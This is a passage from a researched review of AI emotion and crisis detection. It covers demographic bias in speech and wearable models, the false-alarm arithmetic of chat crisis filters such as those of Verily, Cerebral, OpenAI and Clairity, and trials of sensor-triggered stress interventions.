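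Some large gaps between the sexes are partly products of the measure. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, report an F1 for depression of 22% for men and 62% for women. But depressed speakers supplied 19% of the men's test clips and 74% of the women's. Calling every clip depressed would score about 32% for men and 85% for women, so the model was poor for both. (In the Brazilian WhatsApp study, Otani and colleagues also had lower accuracy for men.)

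In one small test, age, sex and education predicted depression better than speech did. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* describes models trained in Aachen, Germany, and tested on 39 people in Oldenburg, another German city. Balanced accuracy was 69% using only age, sex and years of education, and 63% using speech. The speech model's accuracy fell to 59% after a correction for age and education. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the fall suggests that part of the apparent depression signal in speech came from the speakers' age and education.

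Error can also differ between groups because a model that learns little from the voice will predict values near the overall average, so its error will be largest for groups far from that average. Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they estimated anxiety in 30 native English speakers giving speeches. Their model's average prediction was 50 to 52 points for every group, but the groups' average self-ratings ranged from 42 to 57. The model therefore overestimated the anxiety of African American speakers by about seven or eight points and underestimated that of Hispanic speakers by three to five. The study included only six African American speakers, so it can't show that the same gap exists more widely.

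Accent can affect a model because it changes rhythm and intonation and can cause transcription errors that change the words a text model receives. Yang and colleagues left out non-native speakers because accents would have confused the comparison. Mazur and colleagues tested only English speech and reported no results by accent.

Inferring mood is even harder when people speak a different language from the one the model was trained on. In Vietnamese, pitch distinguishes one word from another, so a model trained on English could mistake ordinary pronunciation for expressive speech. *Cross-Cultural Identification of Acoustic Voice Features for Depression* found a set of acoustic features that worked as signs of depression in both Vietnamese and Japanese recordings, and adjusting for age and sex barely changed the results. This suggests that the two languages share some signs, but it doesn't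 show that a model trained on one language works in another. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues list narrow language coverage among the main obstacles to clinical use.

### Skin tone and optical pulse sensors

Most watches measure the pulse with green light, which melanin absorbs strongly. Less light returns from darker skin, so movement and stray light can disturb the reading more. These optics are well established, but watches can compensate with brighter light, and researchers disagree about how much skin tone affects heart-rate readings. Some comparisons of consumer devices have found larger errors on darker skin, while others have found no clear difference. Many of these studies included few people with the darkest skin.

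Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, but this doesn't settle whether watches measure heart rate less accurately for them. Oximeters compare two colours of light, whereas a watch needs only the timing of each beat to measure heart rate. Heart rate variability is probably more vulnerable to error than heart rate, since one missed beat can distort it.

An error in the pulse reading matters only if it changes the inferred emotion. The FEEL benchmark compares groups by age and gender but not skin tone, so it can't show how often this happens. Skin conductance sensors don't use light, so melanin shouldn't interfere with them as it can with optical pulse sensors.

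### Neurodivergence, illness and medication

Some autistic people vary their pitch less than listeners expect, and others vary it more. Non-autistic listeners can misjudge the mood of both groups, and a model trained on their labels will learn the same mistakes. Self-reports are a better reference, although some autistic people find it hard to name their feelings. Mazur and colleagues and Karlin and colleagues report no separate figures for autistic people, so the size of any gap in their tools' accuracy is unknown.

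People with schizophrenia may have flattened affect, a symptom that can make their voice show little emotion even when they feel it strongly. Parkinson's disease can also make a voice quiet and monotonous. A voice model could label people with either condition "sad" or "neutral" whatever they feel. The review by Jordan and colleagues includes three studies of psychotic disorders, but it covers diagnosis, and a model can use a flat voice to help identify schizophrenia and still be wrong about the speaker's feelings.

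Speech disorders can produce false signs of depression. Mazur and colleagues list stuttering, hesitations and long pauses among the speech patterns of depression, but a person who stutters may have all three even when their mood is good. The team didn't record health conditions that affect the voice, so its data can't show how often the tool wrongly flags people with these conditions.

Beta blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Fear that would normally raise a person's pulse from 70 to 96 might raise it only from 60 to 70 on the drug (invented figures), and a watch could miss the fear. Sweat glands respond to a different chemical messenger, acetylcholine, so skin conductance may still rise. A model that combines the two signals would then receive a pattern that was rare in its training data.

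An app could mistake the side effects of psychiatric drugs for stress or depression. Many antidepressants cause sweating, but older tricyclic drugs can block acetylcholine, which reduces sweating, raises the resting pulse and lowers heart rate variability. Some antipsychotics, notably clozapine, also raise the pulse, and others can slow movement and flatten speech. The Dutch Garmin study excluded people in treatment for depression, so it gives no direct evidence about antidepressants.

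Physical changes can also distort the reference label. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* applied an existing voice model to pregnant women without retraining it. On the same recordings, the model's AUC was 0.645 against a version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which focuses on psychological symptoms, but 0.510, close to guessing, against the PHQ-8. The PHQ-8 includes questions about tiredness, sleep and appetite, all of which pregnancy can change in women who are not depressed.

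### Remedies for unequal error

Broader training data should help where a model was trained on too few older voices or too few speakers with a particular accent. But it has limits. In the Facebook results, a model trained only on Black users' posts still failed for Black users. Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training on community histories and folk tales. It still wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAVE-rich tweets, only slightly better than the original model's 2.8 times.

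It is just as important that test data include enough people from each group. To measure a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 320 people with depression in each group. If one person in ten has depression, that means recruiting about 3,200 people per group.

Developers can also change how they train the model. Kim and colleagues trained theirs to detect depression while making the speaker's sex harder to identify from the model's features. The gap in F1 between men and women fell only from 40 to 38 points. The overall gains they report are also doubtful, because for two of the three models, the published overall F1 is higher than the F1 for either sex, which is impossible if the scores come from the same predictions.

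Junias and colleagues tried penalising a text model for treating racial groups differently. Sensitivity rose to at least 98% in every group, but the published figures imply that the model also flagged about 85% of people without depression. A model can achieve equal sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone, so developers need to report specificity for each group too.

Separate thresholds look more promising for Kintsugi's gap between men and women. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 143% for both sexes, which suggests that the tool separates high and low scorers about equally well in each but in effect applies a stricter cut-off to men. A lower threshold for men would find more high scorers but also produce more false alarms. Developers could also train separate models for men and women, as *A voice-based algorithm can predict type 2 diabetes status in USA adults* did. Neither approach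 would fix the Facebook model, because moving a cut-off can't add information that the predictions lack. Using either approach for race would also require the app to ask about race or guess it.

Personal baselines handle stable differences well. They can account for a naturally flat voice or the lower resting pulse of someone on beta blockers, but they can't fully restore a response that the drug has suppressed. The app would need a new baseline when the person changed their dose. A baseline for pulse or pitch also doesn't stop a model from mistaking banter for anger.

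Withholding uncertain results helps only if the model is uncertain about the people it gets wrong. Figures in the supplement by Mazur and colleagues imply that Kintsugi's tool withheld results from about 20% of men and 21% of women, although it missed far more of the men with high scores than of the women, so it was often confidently wrong about men. A better rule would be to withhold results wherever the system hasn't been tested. For example, a watch could ask users during set-up whether they take beta blockers, and turn off stress alerts for those who do.

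## Evidence from clinics and products in use

Most apps would show very little if they showed results only where someone had tested the system. Few teams have tested emotion models in ordinary clinics, schools or chat services, and most of those tests are small. Much of the other evidence comes from companies' own figures and from journalists.

### Speech models in a spine clinic

Yeung and colleagues tested three open-source speech models on consultations recorded at a hospital in Shenzhen between January and April 2026. The clinician wore a lapel microphone. The team used 65 stretches of Mandarin speech averaging 18 seconds, one from each of 31 patients and 34 family members. Up to six trained annotators labelled each stretch as happy, sad, fearful, angry, surprised or neutral, and the majority label became the reference.

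The annotators often disagreed. The median Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, which is equivalent to four of six annotators choosing one label and the other two choosing another. Agreement was good for happy speech (0.76) but hardly better than chance for fear (0.08) and surprise (0.01).

Two of the models, SenseVoice and FunASR, gave identical answers and classified 40 of the 65 utterances correctly (61.5%). The third, emotion2vec+, classified 36 correctly (55.4%). Since 38 utterances were labeled "neutral", always answering "neutral" would score 58.5%. The best models beat that by two utterances, which could easily be chance.

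SenseVoice and FunASR recognised 37 of the 38 neutral utterances and three of the six happy ones. They recognised none of the 21 that annotators had labelled sad, fearful, angry or surprised, and emotion2vec+ recognised one. The three happy utterances that SenseVoice and FunASR recognised all came from family members, so neither model recognised any emotion in a patient.

The same answers look much better on another measure in the paper, "macro-average per-class accuracy", which gives SenseVoice 87.2%. This measure treats each utterance as six yes-or-no questions, one per label, and gives credit for every correct "no". If a model calls an angry patient neutral, it gets two questions wrong (angry and neutral) but four right, because the patient was indeed not happy, sad, fearful or surprised. The 65 utterances make 390 questions, and SenseVoice's 25 mistakes produce only 50 wrong answers:

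(390 − 50) ÷ 390 = 87.2%

The table adds the scores for always answering "neutral", calculated from the published label counts.

| Measure | SenseVoice and FunASR | emotion2vec+ | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 61.5% | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| Per-class accuracy, averaged | 87.2% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Per-class accuracy, rare emotions weighted more | 92.5% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Average recall over the six labels | 24.6% | 24.2% | 16.7% |

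A company could therefore advertise 92.5% accuracy for a model that never detects anger. Yeung and colleagues report all four measures and warn that the high scores are misleading.

Sixty-five utterances from one clinic, only three of them angry, can't give precise error rates. But a model that could recognise even half of the 21 negative or surprised utterances would have almost no chance of missing them all. The task may have been harder because the hospital was filming the consultations to post on social media, with patients' consent, and people may have held back. The clips also included the clinician's reply, which could have made the models more likely to choose "neutral".

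The study excluded people with psychological illness, so it provides no direct evidence about the patients a mental health app would serve. Those patients may express more distress than people discussing back pain, or show less of it in their voices.

### Detecting a crisis in chat messages

Chat services usually check messages for signs of immediate danger, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence at home, rather than for emotion in general. This should be easier than identifying a feeling from a voice, because some people in crisis say so outright. Older systems search for listed phrases and pass the matches to a trained classifier. Newer systems use a language model to compare the message with written definitions. The service may then show a helpline number, alert a member of staff or change how the chatbot replies. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*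 (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models.

The health technology company Verily has published one of the more detailed tests of such a filter. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) uses 1,800 messages written by language models. Half described a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder, and half concerned routine health matters such as appointments, insurance and test results. Two clinicians labelled every message, and the filter, a prompted language model, classified each one separately.

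The filter missed nine crisis messages and wrongly flagged seven others, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. The messages were easy to tell apart, though. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the clinicians agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.99). The topics listed for the other messages don't include grief, heartbreak or dark humour, which a filter would be most likely to mistake for a crisis. Sword Health, which released its own classifiers for mental health chats, designed its categories to separate real danger from ordinary therapeutic talk.

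Nelson and colleagues also tested 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset on suicide and self-harm. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The lead author, a Verily employee, was one of the two people who checked the labels in both datasets.

The filter compared well with general-purpose moderation tools, though these were partly built for other purposes. OpenAI's tool caught only 41.9% of the crisis messages in Verily's dataset, but some of those messages involved types of crisis it wasn't designed to detect, such as neglect. It also missed about a third of the suicide messages, which it was designed to detect. However, it wrongly flagged only one routine message, which is an important advantage.

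### Why most alerts can be false

If a service received 100,000 messages and one in 1,000 described a crisis, the filter would catch 99 of the 100 crisis messages if it performed as it did on Verily's own dataset. It would also flag 0.8% of the other 99,900, or about 799, so only 99 of its 898 alerts (11%) would be correct. The next table shows how that percentage changes with the share of crisis messages and with specificity.

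| Crisis messages per 100,000 | Specificity | Crisis messages caught | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 1,980 | 784 | 72% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 495 | 796 | 38% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 99 | 799 | 11% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 50 | 800 | 6% |
| 100 | 85.9% | 98 | 14,086 | 0.7% |

The 11% estimate is uncertain because it depends on only seven false alarms in Verily's test. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.4% to 99.6%, so the share of alerts that are right could be anywhere from 6% to 20%.

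These figures apply to single messages, the unit Nelson and colleagues tested. The result would also be 11% for whole conversations if one in 1,000 involved a crisis and the filter had the same error rates on them. But if an app checked every message in a 20-message conversation and the filter's errors were independent, it would flag about 15% of conversations with no crisis, and fewer than one in 100 flagged conversations would involve a crisis.

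Nelson and colleagues accept that false alarms are unavoidable when crises are rare, and recommend that people review the alerts. A false alarm does little harm if it only adds a helpline number to a reply, but it does more if it sends a message to the user's mother.

### A crisis detector on real messages

A detector can do better than this in practice. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the telehealth company Cerebral used on patients' messages to their clinicians. It used an old design, with a list of crisis phrases followed by a simple statistical model. The system posted the messages it flagged to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists read them and marked each alert as appropriate or not.

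In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% were crisis messages. Some 66% of the alerts were correct, which implies roughly 265 false alerts that month. The table shows 38% for a similar share of crisis messages. The paper's specificity of 97% covers only the 9,795 messages that contained a listed phrase. Over all messages, specificity was about 99.7%, which is high enough for 66% of alerts to be correct.

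Reported sensitivity was 97.5%, but the paper's figures conflict. In the error analysis, the phrase list missed four crisis messages, including one with the words "tired of being alive", but in a table of the same messages it missed 28. If 28 is correct, sensitivity was closer to 93%. Staff read the messages that the system didn't flag, so they could still find a missed crisis message later.

The clearest gain was in speed. Before the detector was introduced, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to messages. With the detector, the typical time before a specialist assessed a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day.

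An earlier test of the same system found a specificity of just 12%. The team had taken most of that test's non-crisis messages from the week before a patient's crisis, when many patients were presumably already distressed. The system could easily distinguish crisis messages from routine ones, such as thank-you notes, but had great trouble distinguishing them from messages expressing ordinary distress. Verily's test included many routine messages and, judging by its list of topics, few that expressed distress without a crisis.

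### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI also reports that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure can't be combined with the one for users, because it counts messages instead of people and uses a broader definition. If crisis messages were that rare, about 6% of the messages flagged by a filter with Verily's error rates would be actual crisis messages.

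The estimates are hard to check because OpenAI didn't publish its detector's error rates. If the detector had a specificity of 99.9% per user, it would wrongly flag almost 1,000 users in every million, so a raw count of 1,500 would be mostly false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for this. It calls the figures initial estimates that could change materially, and acknowledges in a footnote that some flags will be false. The true number could also be higher, since the detector will miss people who hint at their plans or say nothing.

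OpenAI mostly evaluated how well ChatGPT replies, not how well it detects distress. The company used automated graders to score replies in more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because earlier models were likely to fail on them. A new version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 91% of cases, up from 77%. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model.

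The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each had approved half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.42 to 0.54. Experts seem to disagree a good deal about what a good reply is, even when the distress is obvious.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier worrying messages that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. They are meant to catch signs that build up gradually, which systems that judge one message at a time can miss. In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in long conversations about suicide or self-harm improved by 50%. Without the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably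 contained mistakes that could affect later conversations. The update gave no new estimate of how many users are at risk.

### Missed alerts

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

In October 2026, outside testers found a more visible failure in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had announced in August and which is supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, as Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's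 new teen mode isn't safe*. The overall count was two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

OpenAI disputes the findings. According to a Reuters story relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a spokesperson said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours to take effect, so most of the tests may have ended before alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced a notification.

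The test shows that a parent can receive no alert during a child's first hours of trouble. It doesn't show that the classifier misread the messages, because the delay could also have come from account linking or a later step in the alert process. Two out of 450 isn't a detection rate either, because no sensible system would alert a parent to every message. It would be more useful to count how many accounts or conversations deserved an alert and how many of those got one.

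Human review can also fail. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. False alarms make this worse because each one takes up reviewers' time. Adults in crisis may also struggle to set up ChatGPT's trusted-contact option, as Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

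ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions, has also been inconsistent in testing. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* summarises a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave the chatbot invented medical cases. Its crisis alerts appeared only some of the time, even when the user in a case described a specific plan for self-harm.

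An audit of Ash, a therapy chatbot, shows how the choice of denominator can make a miss rate look tiny. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, the audit covered 800 conversations, and Ash's safety classifier had flagged 456 of them. Clinicians read the rest and found 80 high-risk conversations it had missed. The chatbot had still given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of these, so the audit's failure count was only three, or 0.38% of the 800.

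That is a fair count of bad replies, and it suggests that a chatbot can respond sensibly without its classifier, but it isn't the classifier's miss rate. The classifier missed 80 of 536 high-risk conversations, or 15%, if all 456 of its flags were correct, and more if some were false alarms. Those misses matter for any feature that depends on the classifier, such as alerting a person.

### A voice app for suicide risk in Cincinnati schools

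Clairity, a voice app from the Ohio company Clarigent Health, reached about 80 schools around Cincinnati with very little public evidence that it worked there. The company launched it in 2020 as an "objective" aid for mental health professionals. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Cincinnati schools are using an app to identify suicidal kids* traces it to research at Cincinnati Children's hospital, where John Pestian analysed more than 1,300 suicide notes and interviews with suicidal teenagers. The app recorded someone answering questions about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain, then estimated their suicide risk from their speech.

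The newspaper requested records from 65 school districts. None of those that had used the app had data on how well it worked, and most said any results were private to the clinician and the family. A non-profit whose clinicians used Clairity in the schools said the app had identified children they wouldn't have expected to be at risk, but didn't answer requests for numbers.

One former school therapist had recorded 15 to 20 students with an early version of the app. The developers later told him that it had rated two of them as high risk. He already knew about both and hadn't thought either needed to go to hospital. He said that if he had seen the results at the time, he might have felt "more pressured" to recommend hospital. Even if the app was right that these students were struggling, its results could have led him to the wrong decision.

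The only sizeable count comes from a juvenile court that used Clairity on 222 young people. The app rated a third of them, about 74, as medium or high risk. The court kept no outcome data, so it is unclear how many of them needed help and how many were false alarms. Clarigent advised giving everyone in this group a standard suicide questionnaire. If staff had recorded the answers, they would have had a rough measure of the app's precision. A court official asked why the court shouldn't just start with the questionnaire. The court ended its contract after two years, following repeated technical problems.

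The newspaper's reporter, a 25-year-old whose first language is Korean, paid $180 for an assessment. A therapist told her over the phone that the app had detected anxiety but no depression or suicidal thoughts. When she later asked Clarigent for documentation, the company said the app had found no signs of mental illness. The mistake may have been the therapist's rather than the software's, but a customer had no way to tell.

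Clarigent's chief executive said the algorithm "is not biased", though in three of the four Clairity studies that reported race, at least 74% of participants were white. He cited a study funded by the National Institutes of Health but didn't supply its results. The company later said it regularly tested for unfairness. It also said it had tried to help with the court's technical problems, and that safety rules about keeping young people away from the device had made recording difficult.

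When the newspaper followed up in early 2025, two months after the investigation, Clarigent had vacated its office and taken down its website. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* says that executives didn't return calls or emails. It also mentions a 2023 study that supported the app, which Clarigent had funded and its employees and consultants had helped to write. None of this proves that Clairity was inaccurate, but Clarigent's closure makes it less likely that anyone will find out whether it was.

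### The missing denominators

To report how often its alerts are right, a company has to review a sample of flagged conversations and publish the share that were real crises. Cerebral's specialists did this kind of review as part of their job, and OpenAI probably has similar data from its human reviewers. Users would learn more from the share of flags those reviewers reject than from another estimate of how many people are in distress.

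Missed crises are much harder to count. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis and the system misses a tenth of them, only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 is a missed crisis, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 at random, on average, to find one. They could save time by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the cut-off, then correcting the count for the uneven sampling. That would still overlook people whose messages scored very low.

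Crisis services run by people can keep better records. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* uses chats from Sahar, an Israeli service whose trained volunteers label each conversation as it happens. To check the labels, three psychologists independently reviewed 600 chats, chosen in equal numbers from three levels of risk. This sample is good for checking labels, but it can't show how common each level is among people who contact the service.

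Even complete company records stop when the user closes the app, so they can show what someone wrote and whether an alert went out, but not whether the person was in danger or the alert helped.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case shows that people may tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else, which is a strong reason to want detection to work. It can't show how often this happens. Published cases also probably understate how common false alarms are, because journalists tend to hear about conversations that ended in tragedy and seldom about a teenager whose joke triggered an alarming message to their parents.

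## Experiments on acting on an inferred emotion

To learn whether an alert helps, researchers have to compare moments or people that got one with similar moments or people that didn't. They can't infer this from the detector's accuracy. If a one-minute breathing exercise calms people equally well at any time of day, timing it with a perfect stress detector is no better than setting a reminder for three o'clock. Alerts from a mediocre detector might still help if false alarms do little harm and correct alerts lead people to useful support.

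### How a wrong estimate does harm

A missed crisis is most dangerous when other people rely on the system. Parents who have switched on alerts may assume that no alert means their child is fine, and ask fewer questions. A child whose messages the classifier misreads could then get less attention than they would without alerts.

The harm from a needless alarm depends on the response. A breathing prompt during a meeting wastes a few seconds. A message telling a mother that her daughter may be suicidal, when the daughter was quoting a song, could damage trust between them and lead the daughter to write less honestly, and a visit from the police would be worse.

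In conversation, a wrong estimate of the user's mood leads to a wrong reply. Suppose the user who typed "I'm fine" in the opening example really is fine and has just climbed the stairs. A chatbot that answers "You seem upset" will probably annoy them, or it may persuade them that they are upset. If the user is instead hiding distress, a breezy reply may end the conversation.

A score can also mislead a clinician. A high score can lead them to treat someone needlessly, as the former Cincinnati school therapist said Clairity's might have done. A low score could lead them to skip a question about suicide. We can learn little about these harms from trials of triggered support, which mostly measure whether stress falls after a prompt.

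### The Sense2Stop trial

*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) sets out a plan to test whether sensor-triggered prompts to manage stress would help 75 adults in Chicago who were trying to stop smoking. Many smokers blame stress for their relapses. The trial was micro-randomised: the software randomised moments instead of people. Each participant got prompts at some moments and not at others, and so served as their own comparison.

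Participants wore a chest band that recorded breathing and the heart's electrical activity. A model called cStress used these signals to estimate the probability of stress in each minute. It had reached an F1 of 0.81 and 0.9 in two laboratory tests, but the median F1 was between 0.65 and 0.72 against self-reported stress in three field studies. The software grouped the minutes into longer episodes and discarded any episode in which more than half of the minutes had poor data or physical activity.

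In the middle of an episode, the phone randomly either opened one of three stress-management apps or did nothing. It did this both in episodes that cStress classed as stressed and in those it classed as "probably not stressed". The plan was for about three prompts a day, split evenly between the two kinds of episode, until a participant first lapsed. The phone sent no prompt while the participant was driving or within an hour of the previous prompt.

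The main outcome was whether the person was stressed during the next two hours, and the second was whether they smoked. Battalio and colleagues predicted that a prompt would reduce stress, and would reduce it more if the person was stressed when it arrived. The second part of the prediction tests whether the detector is useful, because if prompts worked equally well in calm and stressed episodes, the phone could send them at random and the chest band would be unnecessary.

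The main outcome has a weakness, because the study also used cStress to measure whether the person was stressed afterwards. One of the apps offered guided breathing, and slow breathing directly changes the signals that cStress analyses. A prompt could therefore lower the stress reading without making anyone feel better.

The trial enrolled its 75 smokers, but the team does not appear to have published the main result. Sensor data may have been a problem. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data*, a later analysis of the days before participants quit, could use data from only 45 of the 75 participants. Sense2Stop so far offers other researchers a good design but no evidence that triggered prompts work.

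### Later trials of triggered support

A second smoking trial used the same detector, cStress, to measure negative affect, although Battalio and colleagues describe its output as physiological stress. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) planned to send 38 smokers short mindfulness exercises and motivational messages at moments of high and low negative affect. Technical faults prevented the system from detecting high negative affect as planned, so the team analysed only the other moments.

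In the second week, participants reported less negative affect after a message than at moments when the phone randomly sent none. This effect appeared at moments when the detector had found no distress, so it suggests the messages may help but is not evidence that the detector does. The analysis covered only participants who wore the sensors and completed most of the exercises. They also rated their mood right after an exercise, when they may have felt they ought to be calmer.

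The best direct test is an Austrian study, *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025), which consisted of two trials with 60 and 50 healthy people, mostly students. The researchers first calibrated a chest sensor to how each person's heart rate variability changed with movement. Over the next three days, the sensor triggered a one-minute exercise whenever variability had been clearly lower than expected from the person's movement for 13 of the past 28 minutes. The phone also prompted the same exercises at random times.

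Perceived stress fell slightly after the exercises, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.07 in the second. Neither stress nor rumination (going over negative thoughts again and again) fell more after triggered exercises than after randomly timed ones. Heart rate variability, however, rose more in the ten minutes after a triggered exercise than after a randomly timed one, by about 13% in the first trial and about 9% in the second.

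Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the trigger picks moments when variability is unusually low. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues compared prompted moments with moments that met the trigger rule but brought no prompt, and found a smaller rise after the unprompted ones. However, some of the unprompted moments fell in the quiet hour after an earlier prompt, so they aren't an ideal comparison. People didn't feel the extra rise, even if all of it was real.

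The first trial could easily have missed a useful effect on stress. Forty of its 60 participants never set off the trigger, so the comparison depends on the other 20. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval that includes an extra drop of roughly 0.15 points after triggered prompts, more than the average benefit. In the second trial, 44 of 50 people received triggers, an average of 14 per participant, so its null result deserves more weight. But stress was low to begin with in both trials, and neither included people with a mental disorder.

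Workers in a more recent pilot did no better. In *Multimodal Personalized Mobile Health Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Occupational Stress Management*, Kunas, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 46 employees a wristband and an app called RELAX for six weeks. Either the wristband's readings or a low mood rating could trigger one of 179 short exercises. Daily stress ratings fell a little and work-related distress didn't change, while one heart measure moved in the direction thought to indicate more stress. Every participant had the triggers, so the trial can't show what effect they had. Tailoring the exercises to each user's ratings instead of the whole group's made no difference.

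Choosing the right exercise may matter more than choosing the right moment. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) compared exercises that software matched to the person and their situation with exercises it picked at random. In one phase, stress fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale with tailored exercises and 0.39 with random ones. A person's situation includes more than their emotions, so this isn't evidence that inferring emotion improved the choice.

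Trials of whole programmes look more favourable. *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App* reports lower stress and better well-being among police officers offered a wearable and an app. It cites a randomised trial in which students with a wearable and relaxation exercises became less anxious and depressed over four weeks. Such a programme can work even if the device's stress readings are worthless, because the exercises help or because people enjoy a new device.

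Of these trials, only the two Austrian ones have a published comparison of sensor-timed support with the same support given at random times. Yet Schlicher and colleagues found about 2,900 publications on affective computing and mental health from 1997 to 2024, in computer science and engineering alone. They see early signs that emotionally adaptive support helps, but judge that its clinical validation remains limited.

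### UbiMyTherapist

UbiMyTherapist, the University of Ottawa prototype in Popa's news report, is meant to use watch, voice and text data to offer support before the user asks. It keeps what Al Ghoul calls a digital twin, a continually updated record of the user's history and estimated emotions. A language model uses this record and material from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

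In Al Ghoul's user study, 24 people compared four versions of a chatbot: GPT-4o alone, one with special instructions, one that could also look up the therapy material, and the full prototype. Participants found that the additions made the chatbot more like a therapist, more empathetic and more personal.

These are ratings of conversations, so they don't show that anyone's distress fell over the following weeks. They also don't test the feature in the headline, starting a conversation at the right moment. Testing that would require people to wear the watch in daily life while the system offered support at both detected and random moments, as in Austria.

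The study also can't isolate the effect of the inferred emotion. Unlike the simpler versions, the full prototype had both the user's background and their emotional history, and a chatbot that mentions someone's exam next week will seem more personal with or without their pulse data. A better comparison would give one group the prototype with their own emotion estimates and another group the same prototype with somebody else's. If both groups found it equally empathetic, the estimates would be adding nothing to how empathetic it seemed. Speech may have contributed less than the news report suggests, since Al Ghoul describes the emotion estimates as wearable-based and lists further ways of detecting emotion as future work.

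### Telling people what they feel

Displaying an estimate is also a way of acting on it, and it can change the feeling. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues (2018) gave 64 people feedback from a skin-conductance sensor and varied only the description of what it measured. They told some participants that it measured stress and others that it measured alertness and engagement, and gave a control group no such description. The description strongly influenced how people judged their own emotions, even though many had looked for ways to test the system. Some overrode their own judgement because they thought the sensor had access to something they didn't.

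The feedback in that experiment came from a real signal, so it tested the effect of the label on the display, not the effect of a false reading. *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) describes a program that supposedly rated how positive or negative people's writing about their emotions was. The ratings were random, yet users readily came to trust them. This small qualitative study examined trust and didn't establish that users' feelings changed.

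Two experiments suggest that false feedback can improve or worsen how people feel. In *EmotionCheck* (2016), Costa, Adams and colleagues made 67 people anxious and gave some of them a wrist device that imitated a slow heartbeat. Those who believed the slow beat was their own stayed less anxious than the others. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia* (2018), Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people invented reports from a sleep-tracking watch. Those told they had slept badly reported worse mood and more tiredness during the day than those told they had slept well.

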